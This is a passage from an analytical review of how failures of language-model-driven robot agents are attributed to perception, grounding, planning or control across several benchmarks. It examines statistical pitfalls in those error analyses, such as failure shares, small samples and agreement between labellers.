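Few of the leading manipulation problems are clearly control errors. The grasp model worked from a single image and was not designed for this robot's gripper, so it sometimes proposed grasps that the arm could not reach. The hardware problems included objects above the arm's 1 kg limit, which better movement would not fix. Cameras that had drifted out of calibration were also counted as a hardware problem, but they caused grounding errors because they gave the robot a false position for the object.

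The evidence for the retrieval failures is more direct, because some of them disappeared when only the wording of the request changed. The robot's memory failed on "grey eye glass box" but found the same object when asked for "grey eyeglass box". It failed on "red insecticide" and succeeded on "red spray on brown shelf". Since the room, the scan and the arm were the same, the fault must lie in how the system matched words to objects.

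The researchers also checked for this error before the robot moved. They queried its memory for every object, removed those it located wrongly, and recorded them as navigation failures. In ordinary use nobody would run this check, so the robot would drive to the wrong place. There it might pick up a similar object and deliver it, or it might find no matching object in its new picture and stop, which an observer would probably record as a manipulation failure.

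Liu and colleagues then tidied each home in two rounds and repeated the trials. Navigation failures fell from 15% to 12% and then 4%, manipulation failures fell from 25% to 16% and then 13%, and overall success reached 82.4%. This suggests clutter and ambiguous objects caused many of the failures. But the researchers also dropped some difficult objects between rounds, including translucent and slippery ones, so the improvement reflects easier requests as well as tidier rooms.

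### Why stage counts understate later problems

When fewer runs reach a stage, fewer fail there, even if the stage itself is unchanged, as the invented robot A showed. This happened with SayCan when Ahn and colleagues replaced its language model, PaLM, with a weaker one, FLAN, and kept the same robot and skills. Valid plans fell from 84% to 70%, and successful tasks from 74% to 61%. Execution failures therefore fell from 10 to 9 per 100 runs, even though the execution success rate among runs with valid plans was almost the same, at 88% with PaLM and 87% with FLAN.

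For OK-Robot, the published list of trials in untidied homes gives the number of runs that reached each stage.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs that failed there | Share of all runs (%) | Share of runs that reached it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 171 | 26 | 15 | 15 |
| Manipulation | 145 | 42 | 25 | 29 |
| Placing | 103 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

(The list has 101 successes, one more than the reported 58.5% implies.)

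The correction is small here because few runs fail early, but it affects predictions. With perfect navigation, the 15% of runs now lost at that stage would continue to manipulation and placing, where some would fail. If they failed as often as the other runs, overall success would rise to about 70%. It could be lower if objects that are hard to find are also hard to grasp. Adding the full 15% to the current success rate gives about 74%, but this assumes that none of those runs would fail later.

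HomeRobot showed the same problem in simulation, where the placement stage had a much higher failure rate among the runs that reached it. Publishing how many runs reached each stage, alongside how many failed there, would fix this.

### HumanCLAW, a test with few control errors

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models in a setup that removed most control errors. Each model directed a simulated human body and had to find a named object in a furnished house, walk up to it and, if it was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it.

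Every half second, the model received the view from the body's camera and a text history of its recent steps. It then chose a simple skill and a setting for it, such as the angle of a turn. A separate network turned this choice into full-body motion. The simulator moved the body directly along that path, so the body could not lose its balance, but walls still blocked it and it could still knock things over. The body walked 97% of the requested distance on average and turned through 99% of the requested angle.

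The best model, Gemini 3.1, found the object in 64.9% of the 1,218 episodes and reached it in 42.4%. In the 597 episodes that required sitting, it sat down successfully 16.8% of the time. Clumsy movement can explain little of this drop, so most of it must come from grounding or planning errors.

Raw counts can badly understate how often runs fail once they reach a late stage. Across all nine models, roughly 5,500 runs failed to find the object, 3,706 found it but failed to reach it, and 513 reached a seat but failed to sit on it. Sitting accounts for only about 5% of these failures, but it has the highest failure rate. Of the 726 runs that reached a seat, 71% failed to sit, while 68% of the runs that found the object failed to reach it. Only about half of the episodes included sitting, but doubling the 513 to allow for that would still make sitting only about a tenth of the failures.

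An episode counted as "reaching" an object only if the model brought the body within 20 cm of it and stopped there. GPT-5.5 brought the body that close in 27.7% of episodes but received credit in only 13.9%, mostly because it did not stop. This stage therefore tests both whether the model can get to the object and whether it detects that it has arrived.

Siyao and colleagues used fixed rules to assign each failure to one cause from the logged positions, contacts and actions. Among the runs that found the object but did not reach it, 30% stopped too far away. In another 20%, the body arrived but the model kept going, and in 14%, the body was stuck against an obstacle while the model kept issuing forward commands. Visual perception errors, in which the model reported seeing an object that had left the view, made up 9%. They conclude that perception is not the bottleneck and that the models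 lack "embodied self-awareness".

That conclusion uses "perception" to mean recognising objects. A model that stops a metre short because it wrongly registers the sofa as within reach has made a grounding error, since stopping would be right if the sofa were within reach. If the same reasoning applies to the runs that overshot or got stuck, grounding errors account for about 73% of the failures to reach a found object. This reading is compatible with the paper's data and differs from its conclusion only over whether a wrong estimate of the body's own position counts as a perception error.

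The sitting failures are harder to classify. In 58% of them, the body sat down where there was no seat. The model may have gotten the seat's location wrong, which is a grounding error, or left out the step of turning the body's back to the seat, which is a planning error. The rules count all of these as body awareness failures.

An ablation suggests that planning matters here too. Normally, the model keeps an intermediate goal, such as turning before sitting, between steps. When Siyao and colleagues removed this goal in a 100-episode test with another model, Gemma 4, the share of runs that reached the object barely changed (27% before, 30% after), but successful sitting fell from 18.9% to zero. This shows that a planning fault can produce failures at the same stage. It doesn't prove that missing steps caused the original failures, because the normal system already had the intermediate goal.

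The setup also caused some of the difficulty. The models received no touch signal and no direct information about the body's posture, though many physical robots have both. Siyao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A robot with a contact sensor might make far fewer of these errors with the same model.

None of the three success rates measures damage. When Gemini 3.1 controlled the body, it touched something other than the ground in 39.5% of steps and displaced an average of 1.5 movable objects per episode. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the weaker models, displaced the fewest objects (0.93), probably more because it did less than because it avoided them better. Its episodes were also the shortest, and it never sat down successfully.

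### Where a run stops and where it went wrong

With program logs, researchers can classify far more runs than people could watch. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for simulated robot arms and revise them using the results. The five tasks in the failure analysis included hanging a wrench on a hook, dropping syringes into a disposal box and plugging in a USB-C cable.

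The researchers sorted the failures into ten categories by applying rules in a fixed order. If a run exceeded its step limit or the simulation broke down, they classified the failure on that basis. Otherwise, if an error stopped the program, they used the error message, such as one reporting that the gripper had closed on nothing. If there was no message, they checked whether the program had ended itself after a failed self-check. In the remaining failures, the program finished normally without meeting the goal, and they classified these by the unmet condition.

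Placement accounted for 49% of the failures, and in 93% of those the program finished without an error. So in nearly half of all failures, the program ended normally with the object in the wrong place. An error message would alert the operator, but these failures give no warning, and the robot may leave a syringe lying beside the disposal box.

The placement label covers several types of error. Each syringe was 150 mm long and had to pass through a 55 mm opening. When the language models had no expert-written skills to use, 17 of their 19 first programs carried or released the syringe flat over the opening. That is a planning error, because those programs would fail even with perfect perception and movement. Misjudging the opening's position would be a grounding error with the same result.

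A failure's label also depends on which checks the program runs. If the program checks that the gripper is holding the object after it closes, a missed grasp is recorded as a grasp error. Without that check, the arm may continue without the object, and the same mistake is recorded as a placement failure. Adding checks can therefore change the share of failures attributed to each cause without changing how often the robot makes each mistake.

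As the programs improved, their failures occurred later in the task. After two rounds of revision, perception's share of failures had fallen from 11% to 7%, while placement's had risen from 31% to 39%. The shift was extreme for programs written by DeepSeek V4, one of the language models. At first, 70% of their failures on the wrench task were perception failures. Two rounds later, every failure occurred because the motion planner could not find a feasible grasp or path. The success rate was 0% both times, so it did not show that the perception problem had been fixed.

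The wrench task also directly tests whether the point of failure reveals the cause. Chen and colleagues varied how much information about each run the language model received before it revised the program. With only a report on the whole run, the model kept changing the final reaching movement, because that was where the robot visibly missed, and success on new layouts reached only 7%. The actual error came earlier, when the program located the ring on the wrench incorrectly. Reports on every movement raised success to 45%, but these reports left out steps without movement, such as perception. Reports on the result of every skill, including perception, raised success to 90%.

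More detailed reports did not always help. On the syringe task, a report on the whole run led to 90% success, while a skill-by-skill report led to 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem was already clear from the final state, with the syringe visibly outside the box or lying across the opening.

A stage count or an error log can therefore reliably show where a run stopped, but the mistake may have happened several steps earlier. Intermediate results narrow the search, as they did for the wrench, but confirming where the mistake began requires a counterfactual replay of the run.

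## Why two error analyses of EB-ALFRED disagree

Most researchers have no replay to consult, so they rely on people to judge what caused each failure. Two such analyses of EB-ALFRED, a benchmark of 300 household tasks adapted from ALFRED, produced almost opposite results. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes 55% of the failures of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to planning, 41% to reasoning and only 4% to perception. *RoboAgent* attributes about half of its own agent's failures to visual grounding. A developer would work on the planner or on vision depending on which analysis they trusted.

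### Two agents on the same tasks

In EB-ALFRED, an agent acts by choosing from a list of 171 to 298 ready-made skills, such as "find an apple" or "pick up the apple", and the simulator performs the movement. The tasks come in six groups of 50, one of which has plain instructions. In the other five, the instructions describe objects indirectly, surround the request with extra text, identify objects by appearance, identify them by location, or require long sequences of steps.

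Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o without special training. Its prompt contained the instruction, the current camera image, the list of skills, ten worked examples and a history of past actions with the simulator's feedback on them. The model described the image, reflected on its earlier actions, reasoned about the goal, wrote a plan in words and converted it into skill numbers. It could issue several actions at once and planned again if one failed. It completed 56.3% of the tasks.

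RoboAgent uses a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, that its developers trained on ALFRED's training tasks. The same model serves as both the scheduler, which reads the instruction, and the five "capabilities" it calls. These suggest where to look, check whether an object is in view, describe the object's state, turn a command into actions, and summarise what happened. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks.

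Yang and colleagues sampled ten of GPT-4o's failed episodes from each group, or 60 of its 131 failures. They classified each error by where it appeared in the model's written output. Errors in the image description counted as perception errors, those in the reflection and reasoning as reasoning errors, and those in either version of the plan as planning errors. RoboAgent's developers examined all 99 of their agent's failures by hand.

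| Agent | Category | Share of failures (%) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Planning | 55 | Missing steps (23), invalid actions (22), inaccurate actions and mismatched skill numbers (10 together) |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning | 41 | Failure to notice earlier mistakes (17), stopping too early (13), poor spatial reasoning and insufficient exploration (11 together) |
| GPT-4o | Perception | 4 | Hallucinated objects, wrong recognition, misjudged positions |
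| RoboAgent | Visual grounding | about 52 | Objects missed in view, descriptions matched to the wrong object |
| RoboAgent | Misread instruction | 18 | Complex sentences, irrelevant details, long descriptions |
| RoboAgent | Low-level control | 17 | Mostly suspected simulator problems |
| RoboAgent | Ambiguous instruction | 9 | For example, a soap bottle when "bottle" meant a spray bottle |
| RoboAgent | Ignored precondition | 3 | For example, putting an object in a closed cabinet |
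| RoboAgent | Wrong summary of past actions | 1 | False reports to the scheduler |

(The 52% and the two joint figures are what remains after subtracting the published shares.)

Sampling error can't explain the disagreement. Four percent of 60 failures is two or three episodes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14%, far below one half. Sampling ten failures from each group does distort the result slightly, because GPT-4o failed 27 tasks that identify objects by appearance and 16 with extra text.

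RoboAgent completed 78% of the tasks that identify objects by appearance, against 46% for GPT-4o, so it is not simply worse at recognising things. Training may have improved its planning a lot and its perception somewhat, so that grounding errors dominate the failures that remain. Its developers also trained the same 3-billion-parameter model to choose actions directly, without the separate capabilities. In ALFWorld, that version attempted more invalid actions and lost track of its progress more often than RoboAgent did. So the design of an agent affects its mix of errors even when the underlying model stays the same.

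### What the agents learn from text

The skill list names the objects in the scene, and "find an apple" takes the robot to an apple if there is one, so an agent can fetch an apple without looking at any images. When Yang and colleagues removed the images, GPT-4o's success on EB-ALFRED rose slightly, from 56.3% to 58.0%. Its success on the plain instructions fell by about 10 points without the simulator's comments, and from 64% to around 40% without worked examples.

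Two of the benchmark's other suites use low-level actions, where the model has to choose each small movement. Removing the images from these suites reduced GPT-4o's success rate from 57.7% to 17.4% in navigation and from 28.9% to 16.2% in manipulation with a robot arm. These are relative losses of 70% and 44%, within the 40 to 70% range that Yang and colleagues report for low-level tasks. But the smaller GPT-4o-mini did slightly better at manipulation without images, by about four tasks in 228.

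The share of GPT-4o's failures caused by perception errors follows the same pattern. It was 33% in manipulation, where images matter, and 4% in EB-ALFRED, where removing the images did not hurt performance. If the agent does as well without images, a mistake in describing one can rarely decide whether it completes the task.

But better vision could still help in EB-ALFRED. Removing the images, like removing OPEx's planner, measures how much the agent gains from them now, not how much it would gain from reading them correctly. On tasks that identify objects by appearance, GPT-4o completed 46% with images and 52% without them. The difference is only three tasks, but it suggests that the images helped the model little even when the instruction depended on colour or shape.

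RoboAgent's design makes it depend more heavily on vision. Its scheduler receives only reports from the other capabilities, not images. If the object check misses an apple in plain view, it reports that the apple was not found, and the scheduler starts another search, even though the "find" skill has already brought the robot to the right place. GPT-4o could act on the list and try to pick the apple up.

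The developers bypassed this check when they tested the agent on EB-Habitat, a suite with different rooms and objects where its vision worked less well. If the requested object's name was on the benchmark's list, the check reported the object as found without using the image. As a result, the agent sometimes tried to grasp objects that weren't there, but the bypass shows that requiring visual confirmation was partly a choice.

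ALFWorld tests the effect of the interface better because it has both an image version and a text version. It lets agents go only to furniture, so they have to recognise the small objects on it. *RoboAgent* reports 77.6% success with images and 94.0% with text in unfamiliar rooms, or 30 and 8 failures in 134 tasks. The gap is larger for GPT-4o, which succeeded in 24% of tasks with images and 84% with text, though the paper takes these figures from earlier work that may have used different prompts. So GPT-4o, whose failures in EB-ALFRED were almost never counted as perception errors, may have had a severe perception problem in very similar tasks.

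RoboAgent's results also allow a check on its failure labels. The published percentages for ALFWorld correspond to 13 failures from object recognition, six from exploration, six from low-level control and five from ignored preconditions. The text version had 22 fewer failures, nine more than the object recognition label accounts for. Some of that difference is probably because the text version avoids the simulator problems and makes searching easier, since objects are harder to miss in a written list of a table's contents. The labels may also understate how often poor recognition contributed to failures that the developers assigned to another cause.

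### Where each category ends

GPT-4o's 4% covers a narrow set of errors. Yang and colleagues count stopping too early as a reasoning error, although it is a grounding error if the robot's record wrongly shows the task as complete. They also count every physically impossible action as a planning error, including trying to take an apple from a closed fridge. That label is correct if the model registered the door as closed, but the error was in grounding if it registered the door as open.

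If all the early stops and invalid actions came from mistakes about the scene, grounding errors would make up 39% of GPT-4o's failures (4 + 13 + 22). Some of the spatial reasoning errors might also be grounding errors. The true share is probably below 39%, because models also stop early after losing track of a multi-step goal, and attempt actions whose preconditions are unmet even when they have the state of the scene right. Finding out how many of the 39 percentage points belong to grounding would require checking the episode logs.

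RoboAgent's "visual grounding" category is broader. It covers cases where the agent failed to understand a description as well as cases where it failed to see an object. In one example, the object check selected a soap bottle when the task called for a towel. GPT-4o might have described the soap bottle accurately and still taken it instead of the towel, a mistake that none of the three perception categories clearly covers.

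The boundary between planning and the other categories matters most in the manipulation suite, where the model specifies each movement with seven numbers for the gripper's position, its orientation and whether it is open. Yang and colleagues class imprecise gripper poses as planning errors, and attribute planning's 44% share of manipulation failures to them. In navigation, taking three steps when two would have reached the target also counts as a planning error. In both cases the robot may have chosen the right action on the right object. The error is then one of grounding if the model misjudged an angle or a distance, or of control if it judged correctly but produced the wrong numbers. Comparing "planning" shares across the suites therefore mixes forgotten steps with inaccurate movements. EB-ALFRED mostly avoids this problem because its skills don't require the model to specify poses.

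### How better planning raises the grounding share

Shares of failures add up to 100%, so a fall in one kind of error raises the share of every other kind. Suppose a robot fails 40 of 100 tasks, 30 because of planning and 10 because of grounding. Grounding errors make up 25% of its failures. If a new planner reduces the planning failures to 10, grounding errors make up 50%, although the robot's vision has not changed.

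*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* shows how large this effect can be. Its agent explores the rooms with a vision-language model and writes a symbolic record of what it finds, which a planner then uses. With a 27-billion-parameter model and no further help, the planner solved 15.4% of ALFWorld tasks. With the same records, it solved 95.5% when it was limited to actions whose preconditions held in the record and given a search that compared possible plans.

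The complete agent failed only 4.5% of tasks, so at most about 4.5 in 100 records were unusable. Unusable records can therefore account for no more than about 5% of the unaided planner's failures, but they could account for all of the complete agent's. The share of failures due to grounding errors could rise from about 5% to as much as 100% with no change in what the agent saw.

On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o had about 1.7 perception failures and 42 other failures per 100 tasks, while RoboAgent had about 17 grounding failures and 16 others. If GPT-4o had only 16 other failures, perception's share of its failures would rise from 4% to 10%. Some of the runs that no longer failed for other reasons would fail because of perception, and if they did so at the same rate as the rest, the share would reach about 14%. Better planning alone therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the two analyses.

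The gap closes completely if the broad reading of grounding is also correct. Grounding would then account for 39% of GPT-4o's failures, or about 17 per 100 tasks, the same as for RoboAgent. The two agents would differ only in their other failures, about 27 per 100 tasks for GPT-4o and 16 for RoboAgent. This explanation relies on an upper limit and is only a possibility, but it shows that the two analyses don't have to contradict each other.

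Relabeling both sets of failures under a single rule would test this. So would rerunning RoboAgent with the simulator supplying the results of its object check. RoboAgent's developers had already built perfect versions of its capabilities to check their training data. With these, and some deliberately bad search advice, about 16,000 of 21,000 sequences succeeded. The rest failed because the simulators didn't match or the agent ran out of steps, so perfect grounding would probably not bring RoboAgent close to 100% success either.

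### Which of several errors gets the blame

Yang and colleagues define their categories in detail but don't explain how they handled runs with more than one error. For FILM, Min and colleagues used a version of the earliest-error rule. They assigned each failed episode to the error that came earliest in the agent's sequence of modules: language processing, finding the object, interacting with it, and navigating.

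| Cause of failure in FILM | Familiar rooms (%) | New rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target object not found | 23.3 | 26.1 |
| Target inside a closed container | 18.4 | 16.2 |
| Language processing | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Failed interaction | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Collisions | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Other | 25.8 | 13.7 |

This rule tends to attribute failures to language processing, which runs once, before everything else in an episode. In new rooms, it attributes 24.5% of failures to language, or about 20 of every 100 episodes. Yet in FILM's oracle tests, correct language raised the success rate by only 7 percentage points, even when the agent had perfect vision. So for most of those 20 episodes, correcting the language error was either not enough or not necessary.

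The table also has no row for perception. Poor segmentation can keep the agent from finding an object, make an interaction fail, or cause a loop that is counted as "other". The rows for these three outcomes make up 48% of the failures in new rooms, but they also include failures caused by poor searching and by standing too far away. So even with a clear rule for choosing among errors, the counts may not show how often vision was at fault.

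*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* assigns each failure to the "earliest causal boundary" that prevented completion. The word "causal" is an improvement, because a failure caused by a planning error should not be attributed to an earlier mistake about an irrelevant vase. But applying the rule requires someone to judge what would have happened without the mistake, and that judgment is less reliable than rerunning the task with the mistake corrected.

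The paper sorts failures into three classes. "Exploration/representation" means that the agent's record of the scene was wrong or incomplete. "Grounding/semantics" applies only to the comparison systems, which choose each action directly from an image, and includes actions with unmet preconditions. "Goal not reached" covers runs that continued or stopped without achieving the goal. The figures below are for ALFWorld, averaged over three model sizes.

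| System | Class | Share of all tasks (%) | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase agent | Exploration/representation | 4.5 | 82 |
| Two-phase agent | Goal not reached | 1.0 | 18 |
| Direct policies | Grounding/semantics | 39.8 | 45 |
| Direct policies | Goal not reached | 48.8 | 55 |

The published figures are shares of all tasks, and the last column converts them to shares of failures. Scene errors ended only 4.5% of the two-phase agent's tasks, while errors in the nearest equivalent class ended 39.8% of the direct policies' tasks. As shares of failures, these become 82% and 45%, which wrongly suggests that the two-phase agent is much worse at grounding. Other papers could easily avoid this problem by reporting shares of all tasks.

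"Goal not reached" describes a symptom more than a cause. It includes loops, exhausted budgets and early stops, any of which could begin with a false belief about the scene, so the 39.8% figure may understate the direct policies' grounding errors. However, that figure also includes unmet preconditions, some of which are planning errors, and these inflate it.

### Small samples and unmeasured agreement

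The better a robot performs, the fewer failures there are to analyse. Nam and colleagues' planner ONTOPLAN failed 17 of 150 tasks, a failure rate of 11% with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 17%. The share of failures due to each cause is much less certain. If nine of the 17 failures had the same cause, its share would be 53%, with an interval of 31 to 74%. If only two had that cause, its share would be 12%, with an interval of 3 to 34%.

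These intervals use Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the usual plus-or-minus formula. They are valid only if the failures are a random sample of those the system would produce on similar tasks and every label is correct. Changing the label on one of 17 failures moves a share by 6 points. The two-phase agent's 82% has a similar weakness, because it is 18 of only 22 failures.

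Researchers can check labels by having two people classify the same failures independently. The simplest result is the proportion on which they agree, but some agreement would occur by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people each use the labels planning, reasoning and perception in GPT-4o's proportions of 55, 41 and 4%. They would agree on about 47% of runs by chance (0.55² + 0.41² + 0.04²). If they actually agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

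High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about a rare category. In a sample of 60 failures, one person might label two as perception errors, while another might give that label to three other failures. If they agreed on the other 55, their overall agreement would be 92%, but they would not agree on a single perception error. Studies should therefore report agreement for each category as well as overall.

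The error analyses by Min and colleagues, by Yang and colleagues, and in *RoboAgent* do not report agreement between labellers, and neither does the main text of *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*. The majority vote in the SayCan trials reduced the effect of any one careless rater, but it doesn't show how often the raters disagreed. The 4% and the 52% for EB-ALFRED could therefore differ partly because different people would have labelled the same runs differently, but no one has published a figure for the size of that effect.

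### Benchmarks that test one ability

Some benchmarks avoid having to assign blame by testing one ability at a time. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model a symbolic description of the scene that lists the objects, their states and their relations. According to Yang and colleagues, it has 438 test tasks in two household settings and uses no images. It tests separately whether the model can interpret a goal, divide it into subgoals, put actions in order, and predict what an action requires and changes. Perception can't cause a failure because the description is correct. The model's answers are also symbolic, so a program can detect errors such as a missing step without a human labeller.

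Giving GPT-4o a complete and correct description of each scene would help explain its results on EB-ALFRED. Any steps it still left out would be planning errors. If it no longer left out steps, many of the failures classed as "planning" and "reasoning" would have come from missing or false information.

*AsgardBench* (2026) keeps the images but removes navigation and manipulation, so a failure can't come from a wrong turn or a missed grasp. It tests whether a model revises its plan when an image shows that the plan no longer fits the scene. For example, a plan to wash a mug should change if the mug turns out to be clean. But if the model washes the clean mug, it may have failed to detect that the mug was clean, or it may have detected this and washed it anyway.

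*BEAR* (2026) separates the abilities further by testing multimodal models one skill at a time. It finds that many failures that look like reasoning errors are caused by perception. This is a reason to doubt Yang and colleagues' labels, which are based on the stage where an error appears in a model's written output. A model can misperceive a scene and then reason correctly to a wrong answer, and the mistake may become visible only in the reasoning. *BEAR*'s result doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's reasoning errors in EB-ALFRED began this way, since that depends on how much the tasks depend on perception.

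Isolated tests don't capture this dependence. GPT-4o's 84% in the text version of ALFWorld is close to what an isolated planning test would measure, and nobody could have predicted its 24% with images from that score alone. An isolated score also doesn't reflect how often a skill matters. Poor distance judgment may not lower a robot's score in EB-ALFRED, where the simulator does the walking, but it may cause the robot to fail most tasks that require it to choose its own movements.

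A planner tested in isolation always receives a true description, so it also never has to recover from another component's mistakes. RoboAgent trained its scheduler to handle such mistakes by giving it false reports that an object was missing or an action had failed, so that it learned to search again or repeat a step. This last stage of training, which also included new combined tasks, raised success from 73.1% to 77.6% in ALFWorld and from 64.3% to 67.0% in EB-ALFRED. RoboAgent did not test the false reports separately, so their share of the gain is unknown. A benchmark in which every report is true could not detect any gain that came from them.

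## Degrading perception on purpose in PRISM and the Lockbox puzzle

Experimenters can use false reports to test a planner as well as to train one. They keep the planner fixed, corrupt its information by several known amounts, and plot the success rates as a response curve. The oracle tests in ALFRED and HomeRobot mostly gave only two points on this curve. The points in between show how much a slightly better detector would help, and whether different kinds of mistake reduce success equally.

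### Dropped objects in PRISM

In *PRISM*, Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in simulated apartments with four to eight rooms. Some of their tasks are plain commands, some are hints such as "I'm tired", and some involve at least three objects. At each step, the agent's perception module lists the objects in view. A language model condenses this list and the recent actions into a short summary and predicts which room to visit next. A planner, also a language model, then chooses one of 21 actions. It can act only on objects in the list, so if the list omits a cup, the robot can't pick up the cup at that step, even if it is right in front of the robot.

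The experiment used GPT-5.2 for both language models and covered 45 tasks. In the baseline condition, the simulator supplied the complete list of visible objects. In two others, the experimenters removed 20% or 40% of the objects from the list at random. In the last, a vision-language model named the types of object in the camera image.

| List of visible objects | Success (%) | Successes if there were 50 runs |
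|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74.0 | 37 |
| 20% dropped at random | 72.0 | 36 |
| 40% dropped at random | 64.0 | 32 |
| Named by a vision-language model | 62.0 | 31 |

The last column is an inference. None of the four rates is possible with 45 runs. For example, 33 successes would be 73.3% and 34 would be 75.6%. All four fit 50 runs exactly, though the paper doesn't explain where five extra runs would have come from.

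With so few runs, most of these gaps mean little. Dropping 20% of the objects led to one fewer success, and using the vision-language model led to one fewer success than dropping 40%. Even for the largest gap, 37 successes versus 31, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (60 to 84% and 48 to 74%). But when Lim and colleagues removed the planner's written summary of its progress, the success rate fell to 38%, a drop of 18 successes that chance can't plausibly explain.

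Those intervals treat the conditions as separate samples, although every condition used the same tasks. A paired comparison is more sensitive because it counts only the tasks whose result changed. If six tasks went from success to failure and none went the other way, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If eight were lost and two gained, it would occur 11% of the time. Lim and colleagues report only the totals, which would be the same in both cases.

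*Alpha* (2026) injects faults into simulated manipulation tasks. It compared a scripted planner with a language model on paired runs that started from the same random seeds. Each planner completed 33 of 60 runs across the fault-free controls and those with physical, perceptual or movement faults. The totals alone could have matched by coincidence, but pairing showed that the two planners succeeded and failed on exactly the same runs. This suggests that the starting conditions and the faults decided the result, rather than the choice of planner.

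A response curve also depends on what other information the agent has. PRISM's agent had a complete and correct inventory of the object types in every room, which still included a fridge in the kitchen when the fridge was missing from the current list. A robot that built this inventory from its own camera would probably lose more performance from the same 40% drop.

The effect of perception errors also depends on the planner. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that randomly added or removed objects in the text descriptions given to several planners. When this happened every five steps, success for ReAct, a method that keeps all past observations in one running transcript, fell from 74% to 62%. A planner that stored the scene as a graph of objects and relations stayed at 93%. The paper's explanation is that later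 observations overwrite a false entry in the graph, while the transcript retains it. A developer can therefore reduce the drop in success by changing the planner, without changing the detector.

### Why repeated mistakes cost more

Engineers divide sensor errors into random and systematic ones, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Flickering hue in a camera image is a random error, while a calibration error, such as one that puts every object 3 cm too far to the left, is systematic. Taking more readings reduces only the random error. If each reading contains a fixed bias b and independent noise with standard deviation σ, the average of n readings still has bias b, but the standard deviation of its noise falls to σ/√n.

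The same logic applies to missed objects. Suppose a detector has an independent 40% chance of missing an object on each look. The chance that it misses a given object three times in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so a task that needs three objects, with three looks at each, remains possible in about 82% of runs (0.936³). Another detector would score better on most vision benchmarks because it misses only 10% of objects, but it misses those on every look. The same task then remains possible in only 73% of runs (0.9³), however long the robot searches.

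*Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) reports an extreme case of this in a simulated robot that crosses a map without language instructions. Before each move, the robot scans the squares it is about to enter until it has enough evidence that they are free. With independent noise, it completed all 324 test missions without a collision. More noise only increased the average number of scans per mission, from 64 at the lowest noise level to 191 at the highest. When each square instead had its own persistent bias, the robot completed none of 54 missions.

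Lim and colleagues argue that their vision-language model did poorly because it tended to miss the objects a task depended on, such as the fridge when the robot had to fill a container. A random drop is no more likely to remove the fridge than a vase, and the robot can usually recover by moving closer.

The explanation is plausible, but the results don't establish it. The comparison with the 40% drop rests on one run, and the paper doesn't report what share of objects the vision-language model missed. If it missed half of them, random errors at the same rate might have done as much damage. A fairer control would drop objects at random at the model's own miss rate. However, the agent used 212,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process) per task with the vision-language model, compared with 127,000 with the 40% drop. This could mean that the agent struggled more, unless the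 total includes the vision-language model's own calls.

The condition was also easier than real perception. Once the vision-language model had named a type, the simulator supplied the identity of every visible object of that type. The vision-language model therefore could not confuse one cup with another, and the 12-point loss does not include grounding errors of this kind.

Systematic errors may also explain why OPEx, the GPT-4 agent tested on ALFRED, did no better with a map that labelled objects by majority vote over several views. If a network mislabels a bowl as a plate from every angle, voting keeps the wrong label.

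### The Lockbox, where better information did not help

In all these tests, worse information reduced success or left it about the same. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found a case where worse information appeared to help. Their robot had to solve a Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle that biologists also use to study problem solving in animals. The Lockbox was a wooden panel with two sliding bars and two rotating parts. Each of these four joints had two positions, and whether it could move depended on the positions of the others. The goal was to move the leftmost rotating joint. The robot had to discover by trial how the joints blocked one another.

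At each step, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 chose one joint, and a robot arm with a soft hand tried to move it. The arm then returned to its starting pose so that the camera could take a new picture from the same place. A trial failed if the target joint had not moved after 20 steps. The experimenters ran ten trials with each of three kinds of observation: colour images, colour images with a depth channel, and a text list of every joint's true position.

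| Observation | Final success (%) | Steps to reach 80% success | Misread outcomes, average per trial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 80 | 11 | 21.7 |
| Colour and depth | 80 | not stated | 26.8 |
| True positions as text | 80 | 15 | 4.9 |

With colour images, o1 misread the outcome of about a fifth of its steps, meaning that it wrongly described what its action had changed. It still solved the puzzle faster than when it received the true positions as a text list. A fixed strategy modelled on human solvers, which also received the true positions, solved every trial and 80% of them within nine steps, so the list contained enough information for o1 to do much better.

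o1 misread six outcomes even when it had the true positions, contradicting the text in front of it. Those mistakes can't come from vision, and some of its misreadings of the images may have had the same origin.

The comparison of 11 with 15 steps is fragile. Each condition had ten trials and reached 80% success when an eighth trial succeeded, so each step count depends on when a single trial finished. Zenkri and Brock report that colour images were also ahead at most other success levels, which slightly strengthens the comparison. The equal final rates are no more certain, since eight successes in ten trials gives a 95% confidence interval of 49 to 94%.

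To get more data, the researchers built a text-only simulation of the puzzle and used GPT-4o, a cheaper model. After each action, the simulator had a set probability of reporting the opposite of the true outcome, while the puzzle behaved normally. They tested probabilities from 0 to 60% in steps of ten points and ran 30 trials at each level, 210 in all.

With truthful reports, GPT-4o solved 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). Success peaked at a 40% flip probability, where it solved roughly 20 of 30, about 2.85 times as many. The 95% intervals for these two results, 12 to 41% and 49 to 81%, don't overlap. The position of the peak is much less certain, because neighbouring flip probabilities also had only 30 trials each.

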